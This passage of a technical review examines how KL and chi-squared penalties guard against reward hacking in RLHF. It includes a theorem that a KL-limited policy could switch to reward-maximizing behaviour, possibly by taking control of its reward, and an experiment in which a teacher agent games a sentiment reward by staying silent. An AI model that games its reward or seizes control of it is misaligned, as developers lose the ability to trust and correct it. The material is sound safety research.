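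In all three tasks, the quantilizers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy. Compared with plain imitation of all the episodes, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Video Pinball was the only task whose reward error met the conditions of the theorem. Carey points out that the trained models only approximate a quantilizer, so they can fall short of its guarantee.

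### Limiting the states a policy reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared bound to compare a policy with its reference, which the KL guarantee doesn't do. They assume that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation, ρ, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Let G be the policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy and G' its gain in average true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Their theorem is:

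G' ≥ (1/ρ) [G − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the standardized proxy minus ρ times the standardized true reward. Under the reference policy this difference has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². If the right-hand side is positive, training has improved the true reward.

In the case of the rare harmful action, suppose that ordinary actions vary in value with a standard deviation of 1 and that the proxy scores them correctly. The correlation is then 0.98, even though the action with by far the highest proxy reward is disastrous. Raising that action's probability alone to a larger value p gives G of about 99.5p, but the penalty term is about 198p, so the change lowers the objective.

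To use the theorem, the designer must know ρ, and the policy must visit only state-action pairs that the reference policy also visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every ρ between 0 and 1, there are problems where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

Here χ² compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. The usual penalty compares only the action probabilities in each state, but small changes in those probabilities can accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had action probabilities close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

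Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad family based on action probabilities, which includes KL, can guarantee an improvement over the reference policy in every environment. In their counterexample, the reference policy has a small chance at each step of permanently leaving a good state for a bad one. Doubling that chance hardly changes the action probabilities, but when the discount factor is close to 1, the policy goes from spending equal time in the two states to spending about twice as long in the bad one. This result is compatible with Brekelmans and colleagues' multi-step guarantee, which doesn't imply an improvement over the reference policy.

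The experiments covered five environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy rewarded average speed and the true reward was based on commuting time.
- In pandemic policy, the proxy left out the political cost of decisions.
- In glucose control, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In RLHF, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward.
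- In a grid world, a robot watered tomatoes and could gain extra proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes looked watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. Higher is better for all scores.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
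|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than its reference. In glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from penalizing occupancy measures instead of actions. A KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on the states visited gave the best result, −10.24. For a language model that writes one response to a prompt, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, so the RLHF row compares only chi-squared with KL. Their scores differ by 0.13, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27.

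These results are somewhat optimistic for all the methods, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strengths using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. Occupancy penalties are also harder to apply. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), has to estimate the ratio of the two policies' visits by training a second network to distinguish their behavior.

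### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the same assumption into an explicit game. Their adversary may choose any true reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy under the reference policy, with a fixed mean and variance. For policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits, the worst-case gain in true reward has an exact formula:

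ρG − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − G²)

The worst true reward includes the part of the proxy that the correlation guarantees. The rest of the true reward is uncorrelated with the proxy and is lowest where the policy's visits have increased most. Subtracting G² removes the part of the policy's shift that the proxy reward accounts for. Because the result is the exact minimum, it is never below the bound Laidlaw and colleagues derived. In the modified rare-action example it is −99.5p, which equals the true loss.

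Liu and colleagues also developed a linear version, in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features such as speed and headway. This restriction makes the adversary less extreme, and a designer can use the worst-case weights to see which features a policy could be exploiting.

They used the same five environments, with five training runs each. The baselines were ORPO, a version of ORPO with a better-trained second network and, for RLHF only, a method that combines several reward models. They chose ρ by searching for the best worst-case result, which gave 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for both RLHF and the tomato grid world. This search doesn't require the true reward, unlike the selection method in the ORPO experiments.

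The max-min policies had the best worst-case rewards and were competitive with the baselines on the true reward. The worst-case result is weak evidence because the method maximizes worst-case reward. A better test, in the traffic and pandemic environments, scored the fixed, trained policies on 1,000 randomly sampled linear rewards at each of several correlations. The general max-min policy had the highest average and lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, although the methods' averages moved closer together as the correlation fell. The linear version did best at some correlations but did worse when the true reward used features missing from its training.

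The adversary can still make rewards arbitrarily bad in states that the reference policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't constrain rewards there. Liu and colleagues left trajectories that enter these states out of their worst-case scores and reported separately how often each policy entered them. Training ORPO's second network for longer greatly reduced those visits. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the network flagged no such states for any policy. Liu and colleagues say it may have been undertrained or unable to detect rare events.

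Neither paper cites Brekelmans and colleagues, whose work is closely related, though both cite Derman, Geist and Mannor's work on reward robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues had already derived the adversary's side of the game for penalties on occupancy measures, with a single budget shared across all states. Their α-divergence at α = 2 is half the chi-squared divergence. Liu and colleagues' formula is a proxy reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy, even though they write that the known equivalence between robustness and regularization no longer applies when the reward errors in different states are linked, as they are in their set.

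## What does the result say about KL penalties in RLHF?

In RLHF, the duality applies to each prompt x separately, with each complete response y as a single action and the base model as the reference policy. If the reward model's errors stay within the budget for every prompt, the trained model's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus the KL penalty.

Developers can estimate most of this from numbers they already log. Lambert shows the usual method in *Lecture 10* of an online course on training language models. Developers sample a response, score its tokens under both models, and add up the differences in log probability. Dividing that sum by β gives the worst-case error for the response. Subtracting this error from the reward model's score gives the adversary's modified reward, which is the penalized reward that RLHF maximizes.

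The guarantee allows a reward model to overrate a single response by at most (1/β) log [1/π0(y|x)]. This limit is high for almost any long response, because each one is extremely rare under the base model. But a reward model can make the same mistake on many responses at once, and then the limit is lower because it depends on their combined probability. Suppose the penalty coefficient is 0.05 (β = 20) and the base model flatters the user in 10% of its responses. The guarantee can't cover a reward model that overrates all flattery by more than 0.115, however much it underrates everything else.

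If proxy rewards are normally distributed across the base model's responses, with variance σ², the best regularized policy raises average proxy reward by βσ². The KL penalty equals half of this gain, so the guaranteed minimum rises by βσ²/2.

### The same policy as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, arrive at the same optimal policy but justify it differently. They treat the base model as a prior over responses and exp(βr) as evidence from the reward. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives a posterior, π*, which is also the policy that maximizes the regularized objective. For any other policy,

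J(π) = V − (1/β) KL(π‖π*)

where V is the maximum value of the objective. Training on the penalized reward therefore means moving the model as close as possible to the posterior, a method known as variational inference.

The formula also shows how much imperfect training weakens the robustness guarantee. J(π) is the guaranteed floor, so if training doesn't reach the posterior π*, the model's floor is (1/β) KL(π‖π*) lower than the posterior's. In the earlier two-action example, this term is the whole gap between the floors of 0.961 and 0.407.

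The two readings differ on the penalty's purpose. Korbak and colleagues start from distribution collapse, in which the best policy without a penalty gives all its probability to the response with the highest reward. Researchers have found that models trained this way become less fluent and more repetitive in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. Korbak and colleagues argue that developers wouldn't want this collapse even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The duality, by contrast, gives no reason to keep a penalty once the reward is known to be right.

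They also argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for the problem. Folding the penalty into the reward makes the objective look like ordinary reward maximization, but they say this doesn't explain why anyone would choose that reward. The duality offers an explanation, because the folded reward is what remains after the worst error within the budget.

Their other argument is that reward maximization without a penalty causes collapse, while methods that minimize divergence from a target distribution work without being reinforcement learning. One of these, Generative Distributional Control, minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction and gets comparable results. This is good evidence that the target distribution matters more than whether the method is called reinforcement learning, but it doesn't count against the robust reading, because the guarantee holds for a policy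 regardless of how developers trained it.

Reward misspecification plays a different role in each reading. In the Bayesian reading, a wrong reward is wrong evidence that produces a wrong posterior, with no limit on the resulting harm.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β. The duality relates β to the size of the errors a designer wants to guard against, but the designer still has to know something about those errors. Their account also doesn't explain why average reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. This may partly be because, for normally distributed rewards, the posterior's gain is exactly σ√(2 KL) at every β, though real training need not follow the same path.

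They also question whether there is a single true reward to recover. In two RLHF projects they cite, annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. The duality can accommodate some of this disagreement, since its guarantee holds for every reward in the robust set. If each person's true reward is in the set, the same floor applies to everyone.

### Stopgap or lasting protection?

Alignment researchers have argued on online forums about whether KL penalties in general are principled, but there is little direct discussion of Brekelmans and colleagues' paper.

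One side regards the penalty as a stopgap and argues that designers should instead specify what they want more accurately and optimize that. On this view, a model that can identify the best answer need not randomize. Designers who want ten different answers can reward each one for succeeding where the previous ones failed, which is more direct than keeping the model close to the distribution of web text. The penalty is still useful during training because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to stay accurate. Other ways of limiting change might do this equally well, such as the clipped updates in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm.

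The other side doubts that feedback will ever be good enough for hard goals such as telling the truth. If it stays flawed, keeping the model close to existing human text remains a defense against reward hacking, because the reward model then only needs to be accurate on text similar to what people write. Some also want the trained model to remain a predictor, with the feedback selecting which kind of text it predicts, and a KL penalty fits that aim.

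The best choice of reference policy depends mainly on whether the reward model's errors will shrink as training continues. If developers keep correcting the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, a recent version of the policy may be a better reference than the original base model. The duality holds for either. It also clarifies the dispute about randomness. A designer who averages over several possible rewards can choose the single response with the best average, but one who prepares for the worst reward in a set needs to randomize.

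The closest this discussion came to the duality was a comment on a proposal for agents that limit how hard they optimize. Citing no source, the commenter wrote the KL objective as a worst case over altered rewards. For a single decision with β = 1, the budget was:

log Σ π0(a) exp(Δr(a)) ≤ ε

Setting ε = 0 gives the budget that Brekelmans and colleagues derived. A positive ε lowers every policy's floor by ε and leaves the best policy unchanged. It also allows proxies that overrate every action by up to ε, which the original robust set excludes.

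The commenter argued that almost every regularizer is optimal for some robust problem, so designers should ask which regularizer matches the problem they want to solve. The proposal's author agreed, but asked how the formula followed from a KL penalty. The author added that the proposal's main contribution was to identify a robust problem worth solving, with a limit based on how well the learned reward predicts held-out data rather than on a guess. The commenter's objection seems right, and it also applies to the 2022 result, because finding an adversary behind the KL penalty doesn't show that real reward errors resemble that adversary's choices.

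### When the base model is only an imitator

Experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) show how the hedge can fail. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains that one reward function served as the true reward, and a simpler one that closely matched it on the base policy's outputs served as the proxy. As training on the proxy moved the policy further from its base, sometimes with a KL penalty, the true reward rose and then fell, roughly along a quadratic curve.

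Such a curve is compatible with the duality. Weakening the penalty never lowers the floor for the best regularized policy, so a true reward that keeps falling must eventually drop below it. From that point, the reward error is outside the robust set.

Cohen and colleagues offer an explanation for why policies can do so badly at a moderate KL divergence. The penalty keeps a model close to its base model, but the base model only imitates people, so even good imitation and a strict penalty don't guarantee that the trained model stays close to people. Suppose people never take some action, while the base model and the trained model both take it 1% of the time. The trained model's KL divergence from the base model is zero, and the people's divergence from the base model is only 0.01, but the trained model's divergence from the people is infinite.

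Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction over all computable programs. Each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. The proof has three steps:

- Take any program that has predicted people's actions so far, and add code that switches to a policy with nearly maximal reward once some unprecedented event occurs.
- Until the event occurs, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so past data can't favor the original.
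- If the added code takes k bits, the altered programs keep at least 2^(−k) of the originals' weight. A policy that makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence of at most k bits from the imitator, however long it then continues.

For example, 20 bits of code would allow the switch at a KL divergence of 13.9 nats. The added code has to describe the reward function, the event and a number used in the search for a high-reward policy, plus a small constant. The bound does not depend on how safely the people behaved.

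More training data helps only by making unprecedented events more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They are a safety problem if near-maximal reward requires bad behavior, for example if an agent can secure that reward only by taking control of it. Developers also don't train language models by Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues respond that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful, open-minded prediction, so if it fails, systems that come closer to it may fail too.

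Replacing KL with another measure of distance may not help. With a limit on total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability, the best policy raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even when the reference is the trusted people themselves. A KL penalty at least keeps the probability of an action at zero if it is zero under the reference.

The robustness guarantee holds for any reference policy, but it covers less when the reference is the base model rather than human behavior. If people never behave in some way and the base model does so one time in 22,000, the guarantee can cover a reward that overrates that behavior by at most about 10/β. If human behavior were the reference, any policy with a finite KL penalty would avoid that behavior completely.

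### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model not trained with RLHF, played the student and also served as the base model. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a sentiment classifier judged the reply. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

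They first tried a constant KL penalty but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They instead capped the KL divergence over a whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat cap and four with the 10-nat cap, and discarded one of the four because its agent learned to earn much less reward.

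The agents learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a silent exchange collected reward quickly. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't make every reply empty, but it still used almost its whole budget moving towards silence.

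GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A KL divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations collected for training had a teacher who repeatedly met a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than from the base model, as their theory predicts. They didn't check the training data, so this step is only plausible.

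The experiment supports one part of the theory, that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern with little KL penalty. It doesn't test whether high-reward behavior is simple in general. Silence was simple for other reasons, and the harm was mild.

Developers who track only the KL divergence per token could miss a large change in behavior. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the divergence per token was lower, but the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often.

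### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious reference policy instead. It keeps a set of the most credible explanations of people's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When these probabilities sum to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the policy asks a person for help.

If the set contains the correct explanation, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from people, so limiting the first also limits the second. The set keeps the correct explanation with probability at least 1 − δ if the threshold for inclusion is below δ times the explanation's prior weight.

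Using the cautious imitator as the reference also enlarges the robust set, but it lowers the policy's floor. The imitator's lower probabilities make every term in the budget smaller, so the set includes every error it would cover with the people as the reference. If the probabilities sum to less than 1, the set even includes some errors that only overrate.

The proposal has serious practical drawbacks. Sometimes no policy is close to the cautious imitator, so the agent must be able to decline to act, ideally with a person available to take over. An earlier theorem shows that the cubed probability of asking for help has a finite sum over infinite time, so the probability approaches zero. Nobody has an efficient way to compute such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible without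 a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant explanations. They also accept that staying close to human behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

### Developers are dropping the penalty

Many recipes for training reasoning models now have no KL term, according to a lecture by Lambert that cites work from 2026. This is a change from 2024, when Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models used KL regularization toward a predictive base model. Reasoning models often learn from programs that check answers, and Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

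The first RLHF work on language models set a target KL divergence and adjusted the penalty to reach it. Later developers mostly chose a small fixed penalty, or none. More recently, GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty in TMax, their recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered reward, so they left it out.

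Attention has moved to a different kind of drift, between the model that generates the data and the model being updated. The two can differ in long tasks with tools because training continues while the data are still coming in and because they run on different software. TMax became less stable beyond 10 assistant turns but had no such trouble below five. Newer methods ignore the training signal from tokens where the two models differ too much. This limits each update, but many small updates can still move the model far from the base model.

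Setting the penalty to zero corresponds to an infinite β. For responses that the base model can produce, the robust set then contains only rewards at least as high as the proxy, so the objective offers no protection if the proxy overrates a response. According to research by Shenfeld and colleagues that Lambert cites, training on a model's own samples still tends to find solutions close to the original model in KL divergence, but this tendency doesn't limit how large the divergence can get.

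A developer who trains without a KL penalty can still calculate a floor afterward, because the guarantee holds for any policy and any β. If the final model's KL divergence from its base is 50 nats, the floor is its average proxy reward minus 2.5 for errors in the β = 20 set, or minus 10 for errors in the larger β = 5 set.
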